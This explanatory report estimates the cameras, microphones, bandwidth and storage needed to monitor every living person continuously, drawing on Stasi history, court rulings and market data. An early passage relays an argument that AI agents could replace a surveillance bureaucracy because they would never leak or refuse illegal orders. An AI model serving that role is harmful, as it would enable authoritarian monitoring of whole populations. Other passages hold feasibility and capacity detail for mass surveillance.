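# What it would cost to monitor every living human continuously: sensors, computing power and electricity

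## What it means to watch everyone all the time

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or much of a population rather than a list of suspects. The most extreme form would monitor every living person at all hours and have a machine interpret the results within seconds or minutes. The world has about eight billion people, and no one runs such a system. Whether anyone could is largely a question of engineering: how many cameras and microphones it would take, how much data they would produce, how many chips would be needed to interpret that data, and how much electricity and money the whole system would use.

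AI has made monitoring everyone a practical question because it can do work for which past surveillance states had too few people. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, from spying, which reveals what they say. Phones, payment cards and apps made surveillance cheap years ago, but spying stayed expensive because someone still had to listen to conversations and interpret them. Schneier expects AI models to take over that work by summarizing millions of conversations at a time and sorting them by topic. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI also removes the need for staff to follow every camera feed and cross-check every bank transaction, which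 no agency has enough people to do.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, made the political version of the argument in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He writes that authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to spy on their citizens, and that AI could replace it with software agents that do not leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. An estimate of the chips and power required can test whether AI could do the work of a bureaucracy that large, but not whether it would be more loyal. Loyalty matters too, because officials who refuse orders or leak have also limited surveillance.

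### The East German baseline

Barak's example is East Germany, whose secret police files are now open to researchers. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012) reports that the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informants in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million. That is one employee for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Counting informants, East Germany had one watcher for every 59 people.

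At the same ratios, a world of eight billion would need about 44 million full-time officers and 92 million informants, 137 million people in all. The informant figure is less certain than the staff figure. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that historians had put the 1989 total at 174,000 until a study raised it. The archive site Stasi-Mediathek assigns only 173,000 of the 189,000 informants to the ministry's counter-intelligence side, which would be equivalent to 84 million worldwide. Many Stasi employees also did other jobs, such as guarding politicians and checking passports.

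Even this effort fell far short of continuous monitoring. Jedlitschka's account of the Stasi's files suggests that coverage was uneven. The central card index covered six million people, about one million of them West Germans. Some personal files fill more than a hundred volumes and others only a few pages, and some people got only a routine security check. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the ministry assigned its informants to selected places, groups and people, but it selected so many that the result tended toward blanket coverage. The BStU, the German agency that took over the files, goes further and writes that the Stasi's staff and informants made "total surveillance" of East German society possible.

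Human watchers could not have gone much further, because watching one person around the clock takes 4.2 full-time watchers, each working 40 of the week's 168 hours. Watching eight billion people would take 33.6 billion watchers, about four for every person alive. If the Stasi had put its entire full-time staff on such shifts, each officer on duty would have had to follow about 750 people at once.

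### Sensing, recording, interpreting, acting

Surveillance involves four activities with different costs, though discussions of it often treat them as one. Sensing turns light, sound or position into a signal. Recording stores the signal. Interpreting turns it into a statement about who is doing what. Acting is the response to that statement, from a phone call to an arrest.

A court brief from March 2026 shows why it matters to distinguish sensing, recording and interpreting. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* reports that 37 employees of OpenAI and Google filed it in their personal capacity, in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War. They define AI-enabled mass surveillance, in a passage reproduced in *I want the deal that the US government got*, as a capacity to watch what a whole population does without interruption,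 make sense of it as it happens and respond. They then argue that the devices and data streams already exist and that only the AI layer to connect them is missing. They therefore treat sensing and much of the recording as done, and interpreting as the part still missing. Their evidence is about the United States, which has far more cameras and smartphones per person than much of the world.

The European Court of Human Rights drew similar lines in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the bulk interception of cross-border communications. The court described four stages: an agency intercepts communications and holds them for a time; software searches them for selectors such as an email address; analysts examine what the search finds; and the agency keeps and uses the results. The court held that the right to private life applies at every stage, and that the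 interference with privacy grows from one stage to the next. It rejected the British government's argument that the only meaningful interference came when someone selected a message for examination.

American military intelligence long defined collection more narrowly. Under a 1982 Defense Department regulation, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, information counted as "collected" only once an employee had received it for use, and electronic data only once it had been processed into intelligible form. An agency could therefore store many intercepted calls without having "collected" them under the regulation. Under the Department of Defense's *DOD Guidelines Fact Sheet* (2016), information instead counts as collected when it is received.

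The cost of each activity grows with something different. The cost of sensing rises with the number of people and places to cover. The cost of recording rises with the amount of data and with the retention period, which is how long the operator keeps recordings. The cost of interpreting rises with the amount of data that a machine examines, and the cost of acting rises with the number of alarms. A system can also skip a step. For example, a camera with a small chip inside can examine each picture and discard it, recording almost nothing and sending a report only when something looks unusual.

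### Continuous, real-time, everyone

In this report, continuous monitoring means sensing a person at all hours and having a machine interpret the data within seconds or minutes. Each part of this definition excludes some practices that people also call surveillance.

On-demand monitoring starts only when someone asks a question. With a geofence warrant, for example, police draw a boundary around a place and a period, such as the scene and hour of a crime, and require a company to produce records of the phones it tracked there. Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* covers *Chatrie v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining location history this way is a search under the Fourth Amendment. The company had to record large numbers of people in advance, most of them of no interest to anyone,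 but the police needed to interpret only the few records inside the boundary. The amount of interpretation therefore depends on how many questions are asked, whereas continuous monitoring requires it for every person at every hour of the day.

The geofence warrant is also retrospective. Schneier points out that stored data lets an investigator conduct surveillance backward in time without having known beforehand whom to watch, for example by listing every red sedan that used a certain road in the past month. Retrospective monitoring can explain an act but, unlike real-time monitoring, cannot interrupt it. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between the two for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Under *Article 3*, a real-time system captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay", and short delays still count as real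 time so that operators cannot escape the rules by waiting a little. A "post" system, according to *Recital 17*, works on material that cameras captured earlier. A network that stored each day's video and interpreted it overnight would be retrospective, even though it might do as much computing as a real-time one.

Covering everyone is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Coverage of 99 percent leaves 80 million people unwatched, and 99.9 percent leaves 8 million. Gaps in time matter as much as missed people. A system that follows every person 99 percent of the time still loses each of them for about 14 minutes a day.

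How much such gaps matter depends on what the system is for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a future in which a single person can easily destroy a city. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, would try it whatever the punishment. Coverage of 99.9 percent would not be enough to prevent this, especially since anyone planning an attack has a reason to look for the gaps. A government that mainly wants obedience can manage with much less. Jedlitschka attributes the Stasi's power to the myth that it was everywhere, and the OpenAI and Google employees similarly argue that a journalist who knows that a call could end up in a log will hesitate to phone a military source. The estimates in the following sections assume full coverage. Most of the quantities fall roughly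 in proportion to coverage, though the people who are hardest to reach probably cost the most to monitor.

One case that tests the definition is a person who leaves a phone in a drawer and goes out. The phone is a worn sensor, meaning one that is supposed to move with its owner, but it now reports only the drawer's position. The system may detect that the phone has been oddly still, and Schneier mentions searching for pairs of phones that switch off as they approach each other and come back on an hour later, moving apart. These signs reveal that someone has slipped out of view, but the system still isn't observing the person, so the person counts as unwatched while the phone is left behind or off.

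A second case is a camera whose footage no person or software ever examines. The European court would consider the recording alone an interference with privacy, but it is not continuous monitoring because nothing interprets the footage. Most of the money goes to hardware and storage, and none goes to AI. If someone later connects a model to the camera, the cost of interpretation begins that day, and the old footage becomes searchable too.

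A camera that counts heads in a busy square is a fixed sensor, meaning it is attached to a place and captures whoever happens to be there. Its software interprets the picture in real time but monitors the square rather than any particular person. To monitor the people, the system must also identify each of them, by matching faces against a database or by following each person from one camera to the next. A worn sensor mostly avoids that step, provided the right person is wearing it.

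### Units

A bit is a one or a zero, and eight bits make a byte. A sensor's bit rate is the number of bits it sends each second. Speech stays intelligible at 16 kilobits (16,000 bits) per second, and a modest video stream takes about 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

AI models take in and produce data as tokens. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A picture becomes hundreds or thousands of tokens, depending on the model and the level of detail the user chooses. Running a trained model on new data is called inference.

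Inference consists of arithmetic. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Larger models need more of these operations for every token. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, can perform roughly a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) of them per second at the precision common in AI work. Because companies use many different chips, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the H100's capacity counts as two.

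A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. An H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, so it uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours in a day at full load. Facility power is the data center's total draw, including cooling and networking as well as the chips. For eight billion people, one watt per person is 8 gigawatts, or about 70 terawatt-hours over a year.

### Five grades of monitoring

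"Watching" a person can mean anything from tracking their location to assigning them a full-time minder, and the cost varies enormously across that range. This section divides the range into five grades.

| Grade | What the system takes in | Per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One position every five minutes | 288 positions |
| Audio | The sound around the person at 16 kilobits per second, with a transcript | 173 megabytes |
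| Sampled-image | One picture every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a picture | 8,640 pictures, 8.6 million tokens |
| Full-video | One 1-megabit-per-second stream, interpreted once a second at 1,000 tokens a picture | 10.8 gigabytes, 86.4 million tokens |
| Dedicated-AI | Whatever an AI system with its own data-center chip needs to watch one person | 24 hours of one chip |

The location grade records a position every five minutes, and it counts as continuous because the sampling never stops and software can process each position immediately. It is more intrusive than it looks, even though a few hours of data contain only a few dozen positions. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court ruled that a geofence warrant is a search. That case concerned only a few hours of location data, while the earlier *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned days or months, according to the UNC School of Government's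 *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

The audio grade applies what Schneier calls spying to every conversation. The sampled-image grade uses a 1,000-token picture every ten seconds, the same rate as Patel's estimate for American security cameras. Someone could hand over a package unseen in the ten seconds between pictures. Full video closes most of that gap but needs ten times as many tokens. The dedicated-AI grade comes nearest to Schneier's private detective, with a machine that could follow one person's affairs from day to day and reason about them.

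### The argument in six premises

The case that universal monitoring is feasible, or soon will be, rests on six premises.

1. Sensors can reach everyone, at all hours, including people who own no phone and live far from any camera.
2. Networks can move what the sensors produce, and data centers can keep it for as long as the operator wants it.
3. Machines can interpret it in time, and accurately enough that false alarms do not swamp the people who have to act on the results.
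4. The electricity to run all this exists, or power companies could supply it.
5. Some government, or group of governments, could bear the cost.
6. Falling inference costs will close whatever gaps remain.

In 2019, Bostrom imagined a system in which everybody would wear a tag around the neck. He suggested that it might soon become feasible and affordable as AI analysis improved and prices fell for cameras, data transmission, storage and computing.

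The argument depends heavily on the premise about falling inference costs, but that premise supports only some of the others. Cheaper inference reduces the number of chips, the electricity they draw and the bill, but it doesn't provide sensors or network connections where there are none. An answer for one grade of monitoring also doesn't carry over to the next. The world might have ample electricity for the location grade and far too little for the dedicated-AI grade. The following sections test each premise in turn, starting with the sensors.

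## How many cameras and microphones are needed

Eight billion people could each wear a sensor, or fixed sensors could cover every place people go. The number of worn sensors grows with the population, while the number of fixed sensors depends on how many rooms, streets and vehicles there are, including empty ones.

The fixed design needs far more devices. Eight cameras in a household of four, enough to cover the corners of a few rooms, is two per person. Workplaces, schools, shops, roads and vehicles might add three more per person. Doubling that, so that coverage continues when a camera breaks or a parked van blocks its view, gives ten per person, or 80 billion worldwide.

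Ten is a round assumption and probably a low one, because an ordinary camera can resolve a face only at short range. *Petapixel cameras won't exist soon* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough figure of 3 millimeters per pixel for facial recognition. At that resolution, a 4-megapixel camera with an image 2,560 pixels wide covers less than 8 meters across, so with a 90-degree lens it can recognize people only within about 4 meters. Beyond that range, a network would have to track unidentified people from one camera to the next. Recognizing faces everywhere on the world's 48 million square kilometers of farmland and pasture would take about three trillion such cameras.

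### What each design misses

Billions of people already carry a phone, which suits the location and audio grades well. Its microphone picks up speech through a pocket, though less clearly. Its camera records nothing useful in a pocket, so the sampled-image and full-video grades need a separate camera worn outside the clothing, like the neck tag that Bostrom imagined. That camera faces outward, so it captures the people the wearer meets and often the wearer's hands, but not the wearer's face.

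People can also cover a worn camera, leave it on a shelf, give it to a friend or let the battery run down. Most would want to take it off to wash and sleep. If it spends eight hours on a bedside table, the microphone may still work, but the camera may show only the ceiling for a third of the day.

A fixed camera can record people who have no device or have left theirs at home, but it covers only its own surroundings. An open wardrobe door can block its view, and a resident can tape over the lens. Gaps are also easier for the operator to notice with worn cameras. When one goes dark, the operator can tell whose it is and when the gap began, whereas someone who disappears from a fixed network may be hiding or may just have walked into a field.

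The cheapest arrangement would probably be a worn sensor for each person, plus fixed cameras at stations, shops and checkpoints to catch people who have left their sensors behind. That would need a small fraction of the 80 billion fixed cameras, but only the worn sensors would cover homes and open country.

### Sensors already in use

There are almost as many smartphone subscriptions as people, but many people have two and many have none. Baburajan K (2026), in *Ericsson Mobility Report*, gives the network-equipment maker Ericsson's figure of 7.74 billion smartphone subscriptions in 2026. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026), from the trade association of mobile operators, counts 8.8 billion connections but only 5.8 billion subscribers, or about three connections for every two subscribers.

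Ownership surveys give a better idea of how many people carry a smartphone. According to GSMA figures in TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, 56 percent of the world's population, or about 4.5 billion people, owned one in 2024. GSMA Intelligence's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2026* reports 4.8 billion mobile internet users at the end of 2025. So a little over half of humanity already has a device with a camera, a microphone and a satellite-positioning receiver.

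Smart speakers add microphones in homes. Manufacturers shipped 148 million smart speakers and displays in 2024, according to TechInsights' *Q4 2024 Smart Speaker Results*, and its *Smart Speaker and Smart Display Shipment and Installed Base Forecast* (2025) projected 154.3 million for 2025. If each device is used for five years, about 750 million are in use. Camera glasses are the closest product to a purpose-built worn camera, but they sell in the millions rather than the hundreds of millions.

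Cars are another source of cameras. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *CMOS Image Sensor Market to Reach More than $30B by 2030* estimates that 236 million car cameras were shipped in 2023, almost three per vehicle. Many of these point at the road for driver assistance, but carmakers are also adding cameras that watch the cabin.

### The estimate of one billion surveillance cameras

Surveillance cameras are harder to count than phones. The familiar figure of one billion comes from a forecast by the market-research firm IHS Markit. Security Today's *Study* (2019) reported the firm's estimate that 770 million cameras were already in place, about 54 percent of them in China, and its forecast that there would be more than one billion by 2021.

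The figure of 770 million cameras is also an estimate. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report* (2019) bases it on yearly shipments, which the firm had tracked since 2004. Such an estimate has to subtract the cameras that owners have removed, so it depends on how long cameras stay in use. If manufacturers shipped 150 million a year, for example, an average life of five years would mean 750 million in use, and eight years would mean 1.2 billion.

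The first estimate in the series, for 2014, comes from Jenkins's (2015) *245 Million Video Surveillance Cameras Installed Globally In 2014*, written for IHS. *IHS Reports 245 Million Security Cameras Are Installed Worldwide*, from the trade publication IPVM, calls IHS's ranking of Samsung Techwin as second among manufacturers "a bit unlikely". It also lists about 78 percent of the cameras as analog or other types, most of which would need extra equipment to join a digital network.

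The estimates also leave out many cameras. Biometric Update's *Global sales of video surveillance equipment projected to surpass $20 billion* describes the 770 million as professionally installed, which would exclude the doorbell and baby cameras that people install themselves.

ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecasts 1.2 billion surveillance cameras in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with IHS Markit's forecast. If both were right, the world would add only about 200 million cameras in the nine years after 2021, fewer than IHS Markit expected it to add in the two years before. Either growth slowed sharply or the two firms count different things.

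There is evidence that growth did slow. China's professional video surveillance market shrank in 2025 for the fourth year running, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Novaira*, and upgrades and replacements are taking the place of new projects there. An interview in the trade magazine asmag describes similar demand in North America and Western Europe. But the method behind ABI Research's *Video Surveillance Camera Installed Base* (2023) is no more reliable than IHS Markit's. The report bases its forecasts on ABI's earlier datasets and on interviews with manufacturers and service providers.

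About one billion is a reasonable working figure for professionally installed cameras, but it could be wrong by several hundred million in either direction. The error matters little here because one billion cameras are 1.25 percent of the 80 billion in the fixed design, and even two billion would be 2.5 percent. The existing cameras are unevenly spread. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* places the "vast majority" in China and forecasts 148 million in North America and 128 million in Europe for 2030.

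### Years of production

The components would be much easier to supply than the finished devices. Yole Group's *Camera modules reimagined* reports that manufacturers shipped 7 billion compact camera modules in 2024, each with an image sensor and a lens. Yole Group's *Microphones, Microspeakers and Audio Processing 2025* puts the chipmaker Infineon's 2024 volume at 2.6 billion microphones and its market share at 38 percent, which implies a total of about 6.8 billion.

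Output of finished devices is much lower. The research firm IDC forecasts 1.09 billion smartphones in 2026 and 953 million in 2027 (reported in Baburajan K, 2026, *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*). The two IHS estimates imply that the number of surveillance cameras in use grew by about 105 million a year between 2014 and 2019. Output was higher because some new cameras replaced old ones.

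| Present output | 8 billion worn sensors | 80 billion fixed sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Camera modules, 7 billion a year | 1.1 years | 11.4 years |
| Microphones, 6.8 billion a year | 1.2 years | 11.8 years |
| Smartphones, 1.09 billion a year | 7.3 years | – |
| Surveillance cameras, 105 million a year | – | 760 years |

Even if surveillance-camera output were actually twice as high, the fixed design would require nearly 400 years of production. Factories could expand, and the optics would not be the main obstacle, since the camera modules would take 11 years of production. But that figure assumes that every module goes to surveillance and that no camera fails in the meantime.

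The industry could supply the worn design without making more image sensors than it does now. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone CIS Shipments Climb 2% YoY in 2024* (2025) counts 4.4 billion smartphone image sensors in 2024, an average of 3.7 per phone. If phone makers fitted only one camera to each phone, they would free about 3.2 billion sensors a year, enough to give everyone a worn camera in two and a half years.

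### Price, lifespan and power

The devices in a sensor network also need constant replacement. The table below gives working values for three devices. The phone's price is GSMA's 2024 median for an entry-level internet phone in low- and middle-income countries, as reported in TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. The other prices, the failure rates, the retirement ages and the power figures are round assumptions.

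| | Cheap phone | Worn camera | Networked fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device price | $54 | $100 | $100 |
| Installation | None | $10 to hand out and register | $150 |
| Lost or broken each year | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Retired after | 5 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Average life | 4.1 years | 3.2 years | 8.0 years |
| Average power draw | 0.7 watts | 0.3 watts for pictures, 2 watts for video | 5 watts |
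| Number needed | 8 billion | 8 billion | 80 billion |
| Replacements each year | 2.0 billion | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |

The average life is calculated from the two rows above it. If a fraction *f* of the devices fails each year and the operator retires the survivors after *L* years, the average device lasts (1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*L*</sup>) / *f* years. For the phone, that is (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) / 0.1, or 4.1 years. The number of devices replaced each year is the total number of devices divided by their average life.

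Market figures support a phone life of roughly this length. About 4.5 billion owners and 2024 sales of 1.2 billion phones suggest a life of just under four years. Dividing Ericsson's subscriptions by 2025 shipments gives about six years, which is probably too long because one phone can hold two subscriptions. Lifespans may be rising, since *Global Smartphone Replacement Market 2026* (Shabeer, 2026) finds that owners are keeping their phones longer.

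Keeping everyone supplied with a phone would therefore take about 2 billion new phones a year, nearly twice the output forecast for 2026. If output stayed at the 2026 level, each phone would have to last more than seven years. The fixed design would need 10 billion replacement cameras a year, more than the world's entire output of camera modules. At the present rate of production, the network would stop growing at about 56 billion cameras, because every new module would go to replacing a camera that had failed or been retired. If output reached the 8.6 billion modules Yole forecasts for 2030, that limit would rise to about 69 billion, still short of the 80 billion the design requires.

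Battery capacity limits worn cameras. A phone that uses one 15-watt-hour charge a day draws about 0.7 watts on average, including losses in the charger. A worn camera that streams video at 2 watts needs 48 watt-hours a day, about three times what the phone's battery holds, so its wearer would have to carry a heavy battery or recharge a smaller one several times a day. Taking one picture every ten seconds uses much less power, because the camera can switch off most of its circuits between pictures. Fixed cameras avoid the battery limit, but each needs a cable or a solar panel.

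### Why upkeep costs more than the device

Buying a fixed camera costs less than installing, maintaining and powering it, even if labor and electricity are cheap. Suppose the $100 camera costs $150 to mount and wire, and a technician visits twice in eight years at $50 a visit. At 5 watts, it uses about 44 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $53 over eight years at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is about $400, and the camera itself is a quarter of that. A cheaper camera would barely reduce the total, because the installation and maintenance would still require the same labor.

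Actual systems can cost far more. Strategy&, a consulting firm that is part of PwC, estimates that a system of about 200 AI-enabled cameras in a small area costs $650,000 to $1 million over its lifetime, or $3,000 to $5,000 per camera. This includes installation and operation, but the firm gives no breakdown. The estimate is for Gulf states and comes from a paper that urges their governments to earn money from the footage. A very large buyer would presumably pay less, and labor is cheaper in most of the world, but even $300 per camera, a tenth of the lower figure, would be three times the assumed price of the camera.

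Phones look cheap as surveillance devices because their owners install them, charge them and usually pay for the connection. The $54 handset costs about 15.6 percent of a month's GDP per person in low- and middle-income countries, or 1.3 percent of a year's. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, puts the global median price of a basic mobile data plan at 1.2 percent of national income per person (ITU 2026). A year of data therefore costs about as much as the handset, and considerably more in the least developed countries, where the median is 6.1 percent.

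Handset prices are also rising. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) reports that memory makes up more than 65 percent of component costs in the cheapest phones. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, but sales in that range fell by almost 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Baburajan K reports that IDC expects the average smartphone to cost $586 in 2026 and $682 in 2027. IDC also expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

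The cause is the construction of AI data centers, whose owners have committed to buying about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects little relief before the second half of 2028. These data centers, which would also interpret the recordings, are making the phones that record them more expensive. A purpose-built tag without a screen or apps would need much less memory, so the shortage would affect it less.

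Surveillance cameras are getting more expensive too. SecurityWorldMarket's *Omdia* puts the global video surveillance market at $27 billion in 2025 and expects most of its growth in 2026 to come from higher component prices rather than higher sales volumes. At $100 each, 80 billion cameras would cost $8 trillion before installation, about 300 times what the world spent on all video surveillance in 2025.

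### Cameras overhead

A few very large cameras on aircraft and satellites could replace many outdoor cameras. The number of pixels needed depends on the area and the level of detail, not on the camera's height. At 10 centimeters per pixel, a square kilometer is 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, or 100 megapixels. New York City's 778 square kilometers would take 77.8 gigapixels (billion pixels), according to the LessWrong discussion. A petapixel camera, with a million billion pixels, could cover roughly the area of the United States. A single picture of all the world's land would take about 15 petapixels.

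At that resolution, a standing person seen from above fills about a dozen pixels, which is enough to follow someone across an open square but not to tell two people apart. Recognizing faces takes about 3 millimeters per pixel, which would require about 1,100 times as many pixels, and overhead cameras would still mostly capture the tops of people's heads.

Roofs block an overhead camera's view at any resolution. The camera can record five people entering a building and one leaving an hour later, but often not which one left. Clouds, trees and tunnels cause similar gaps. Because most people sleep indoors and many work there, overhead imaging can supplement the other sensors but cannot monitor anyone continuously by itself.

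### People without phones or electricity

ITU estimates that 84 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone in 2026, so about 1.1 billion of the roughly 6.7 billion people in that age group have none. Most of the 1.3 billion younger children have none either, bringing the total to somewhat over 2 billion. GSMA's subscriber count implies a similar total of 2.2 billion.

People without mobile phones are concentrated in poor countries. Ownership exceeds 95 percent in high-income countries but is only 57 percent in low-income ones. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) reports that 67 percent more women than men lack a phone. Some people borrow a relative's phone, so its location record describes a household better than any one person. Others have a basic phone that they use only for calls. The network can locate it roughly from nearby masts, but it could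 not run the software for the audio grade.

Smartphones leave out even more people, about 3.5 billion. TelecomLead reports that 24 percent of Africa's population owned one in 2024. An entry-level model in sub-Saharan Africa cost $39, which was below the median for all low- and middle-income countries but equal to 26 percent of monthly GDP per person. BusinessDay's *Rising smartphone costs in developing nations identified as a major barrier* cites a GSMA estimate that about 2 billion people live within mobile coverage but lack an internet-enabled device. GSMA expects that a $30 handset could make smartphones affordable for 1.6 billion people and a $20 one for up to 2 billion.

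A government that gave the devices away to monitor everyone would also have to deliver them and replace them when they broke. Deliveries would never end, because about 130 million babies are born each year. Many of the people still without a phone live far from shops and repairers, so each replacement would take a longer trip than in a city. They would probably keep a free phone charged more often than a tag that only records, because they could use the phone to make calls.

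About 700 million people have no electricity at home, so a worn sensor would need a separate power source there. With four and a half hours of full sun a day and losses of 30 percent, a 5-watt solar panel could keep one phone charged, while a worn video camera would need about 15 watts of panels. Ten fixed cameras per person would draw 50 watts around the clock and need nearly 400 watts of panels, plus batteries for the night.

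## Sending and storing the recordings

The second premise is that networks can carry the sensors' data to computers that can interpret it, and that data centers can store it for as long as the operator wants. Whether this holds depends heavily on the grade of monitoring. A year of everyone's locations would fit on about 400 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, while a year of everyone's video would fill 1.6 billion of them.

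### How much data each grade produces

Recording one position every five minutes produces 105,120 positions a year. In *Recording Everything*, a Brookings Institution paper on surveillance by authoritarian governments, the electrical engineer John Villasenor (2011) allows up to 75 bits for each position. Forty-six would be enough, 23 each for latitude and longitude, because 23 bits can number 8.4 million steps, which divides the globe into strips a few meters wide. At 75 bits, a year of positions comes to 7.9 million bits, or just under 1 megabyte. For eight billion people, it is about 8 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

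The audio grade produces 173 megabytes per person per day, or 63 gigabytes a year. Eight billion people would produce 0.5 zettabytes a year (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes).

The data volume of the sampled-image grade depends on the size of each picture file, which can vary even if every picture becomes 1,000 tokens. If each file is 100 kilobytes, the 8,640 daily pictures take up 864 megabytes. Video takes up 10.8 gigabytes a day, or 3.9 terabytes a year. The dedicated-AI grade would need at least the same video stream, so it would be no easier to transmit or store.

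| Grade | Bit rate per person | Per person per year | Everyone, per year | Everyone, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.25 bits per second | 1 megabyte | 8 petabytes | 2 gigabits |
| Audio | 16 kilobits per second | 63 gigabytes | 0.5 zettabytes | 128 terabits |
| Sampled-image | 80 kilobits per second | 315 gigabytes | 2.5 zettabytes | 640 terabits |
| Full-video | 1 megabit per second | 3.9 terabytes | 31.5 zettabytes | 8 petabits |

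The location figure leaves out the addresses and other labels that networks attach to every message. These labels can take up more data than the position, but if they added 100 bytes to each message, the world's location traffic would still be only about 20 gigabits per second.

All these figures assume one worn sensor per person. Ten fixed cameras per person would produce up to ten times as much video, or 315 zettabytes a year. The actual increase would be smaller, because a fixed camera can stop sending video when a room is empty.

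### How compression sets the rates

Telephone sound starts as 8,000 measurements per second of 8 bits each, or 64 kilobits per second. Speech software reduces this by sending a few numbers many times a second for the pitch and the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat, instead of the sound wave itself. The receiver rebuilds the sound from these numbers. The audio grade uses 16 kilobits per second, a quarter of the original rate, and some telephone systems use 8 kilobits or less.

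Those systems work best with one person speaking close to the microphone. A phone in a coat pocket at a noisy dinner picks up several muffled voices at once, and compressing that recording further would probably make the transcript worse. Pausing the recorder when nobody is speaking is a safer way to save data. If a person is within earshot of speech for eight hours a day, this cuts the amount of data by two thirds.

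Video needs far more compression. A camera that takes five pictures a second, each 720 by 480 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, produces about 41 megabits per second. Villasenor estimates that compression reduces this to about 1 megabit per second. The software sends a complete picture only occasionally, and between those pictures it sends mainly what has changed. It also drops fine detail that viewers are unlikely to notice.

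A camera looking down an empty corridor therefore produces little data. When a camera is worn on the chest of someone walking, the whole picture shifts with every step, so it is blurrier at the same bit rate. One megabit per second is low for a worn camera. Villasenor gives 2 to 5 megabits per second or more for high-definition video at 30 frames per second, which would multiply every video figure here by 2 to 5 or more.

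The loss of detail is also permanent. If compression has reduced a face to a few blocks of color, a better AI model cannot recover the missing detail from the archive ten years later.

### Compared with today's internet

ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) estimates that internet users generated 7.3 zettabytes of traffic over fixed broadband in 2025 and 1.5 zettabytes over mobile networks, for a total of 8.8 zettabytes. Monitoring at the audio grade would add about 6 percent to that total, and the sampled-image grade would add 29 percent. The full-video grade would generate 3.6 times as much traffic as that total.

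These totals are partly estimates, since ITU received fixed traffic figures from only 29 percent of countries and mobile figures from 37 percent, but even a large error would not change the comparison much. Since 2021, traffic has grown by 16 percent a year on fixed networks and 19 percent on mobile ones. At those rates, ordinary traffic would pass 31.5 zettabytes a year around 2034. If someone pays for them, the telecommunications industry can evidently build networks for that much data within about a decade.

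The direction of the traffic is a harder problem, because people mostly download and surveillance would consist almost entirely of uploads. Ericsson (2026) reports that mobile networks carried 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026 (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte), and that uploads typically make up about 10% of traffic, or roughly 23 exabytes a month. Audio from everyone would come to 42 exabytes a month, pictures to 210 and video to about 2,600, which is 115 times the present mobile uploads.

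Ericsson's total is well above ITU's, partly because it includes home broadband delivered over mobile networks. Using ITU's figure would make the shortfall larger.

Mobile networks would not have to carry all the data. People spend much of the day near Wi-Fi, at least in richer countries, so their sensors could use the household's fixed connection. But a family of four at the full-video grade would upload 1.3 terabytes a month, while the average fixed connection in a high-income country carries 505 gigabytes, uploads and downloads combined. A fiber connection could easily handle the family's steady 4 megabits per second, but it would take up much or all of the upload capacity of many older copper lines.

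Even audio would be a large load in low-income countries. Continuous audio needs 5.3 gigabytes per month, while ITU puts average mobile traffic there at 3.4 gigabytes per subscription per month in 2026.

### Why the radio cell fills up first

Everyone within a mobile mast's cell shares a limited band of radio frequencies, and operators have given most of that capacity to downloads. Phones also transmit much more weakly than masts, so a phone at the edge of a cell may receive video well but send it poorly.

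Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026) models uploads in a typical urban area with 1,155 subscribers per square kilometer. In its most demanding scenario, with heavy use of AI glasses and AI assistants, uploads grow fivefold from 2025 to 2031 but reach no more than about 250 megabits per second per square kilometer, which implies a 2025 level of about 50.

Continuous audio from all 1,155 subscribers would add 18 megabits per second per square kilometer, which existing networks might be able to carry in many places. Pictures would add 92 megabits, bringing the total to about three times the 2025 level, the same increase as in Ericsson's medium scenario for 2031. Video would add 1,155 megabits, more than four times the total in the most demanding scenario.

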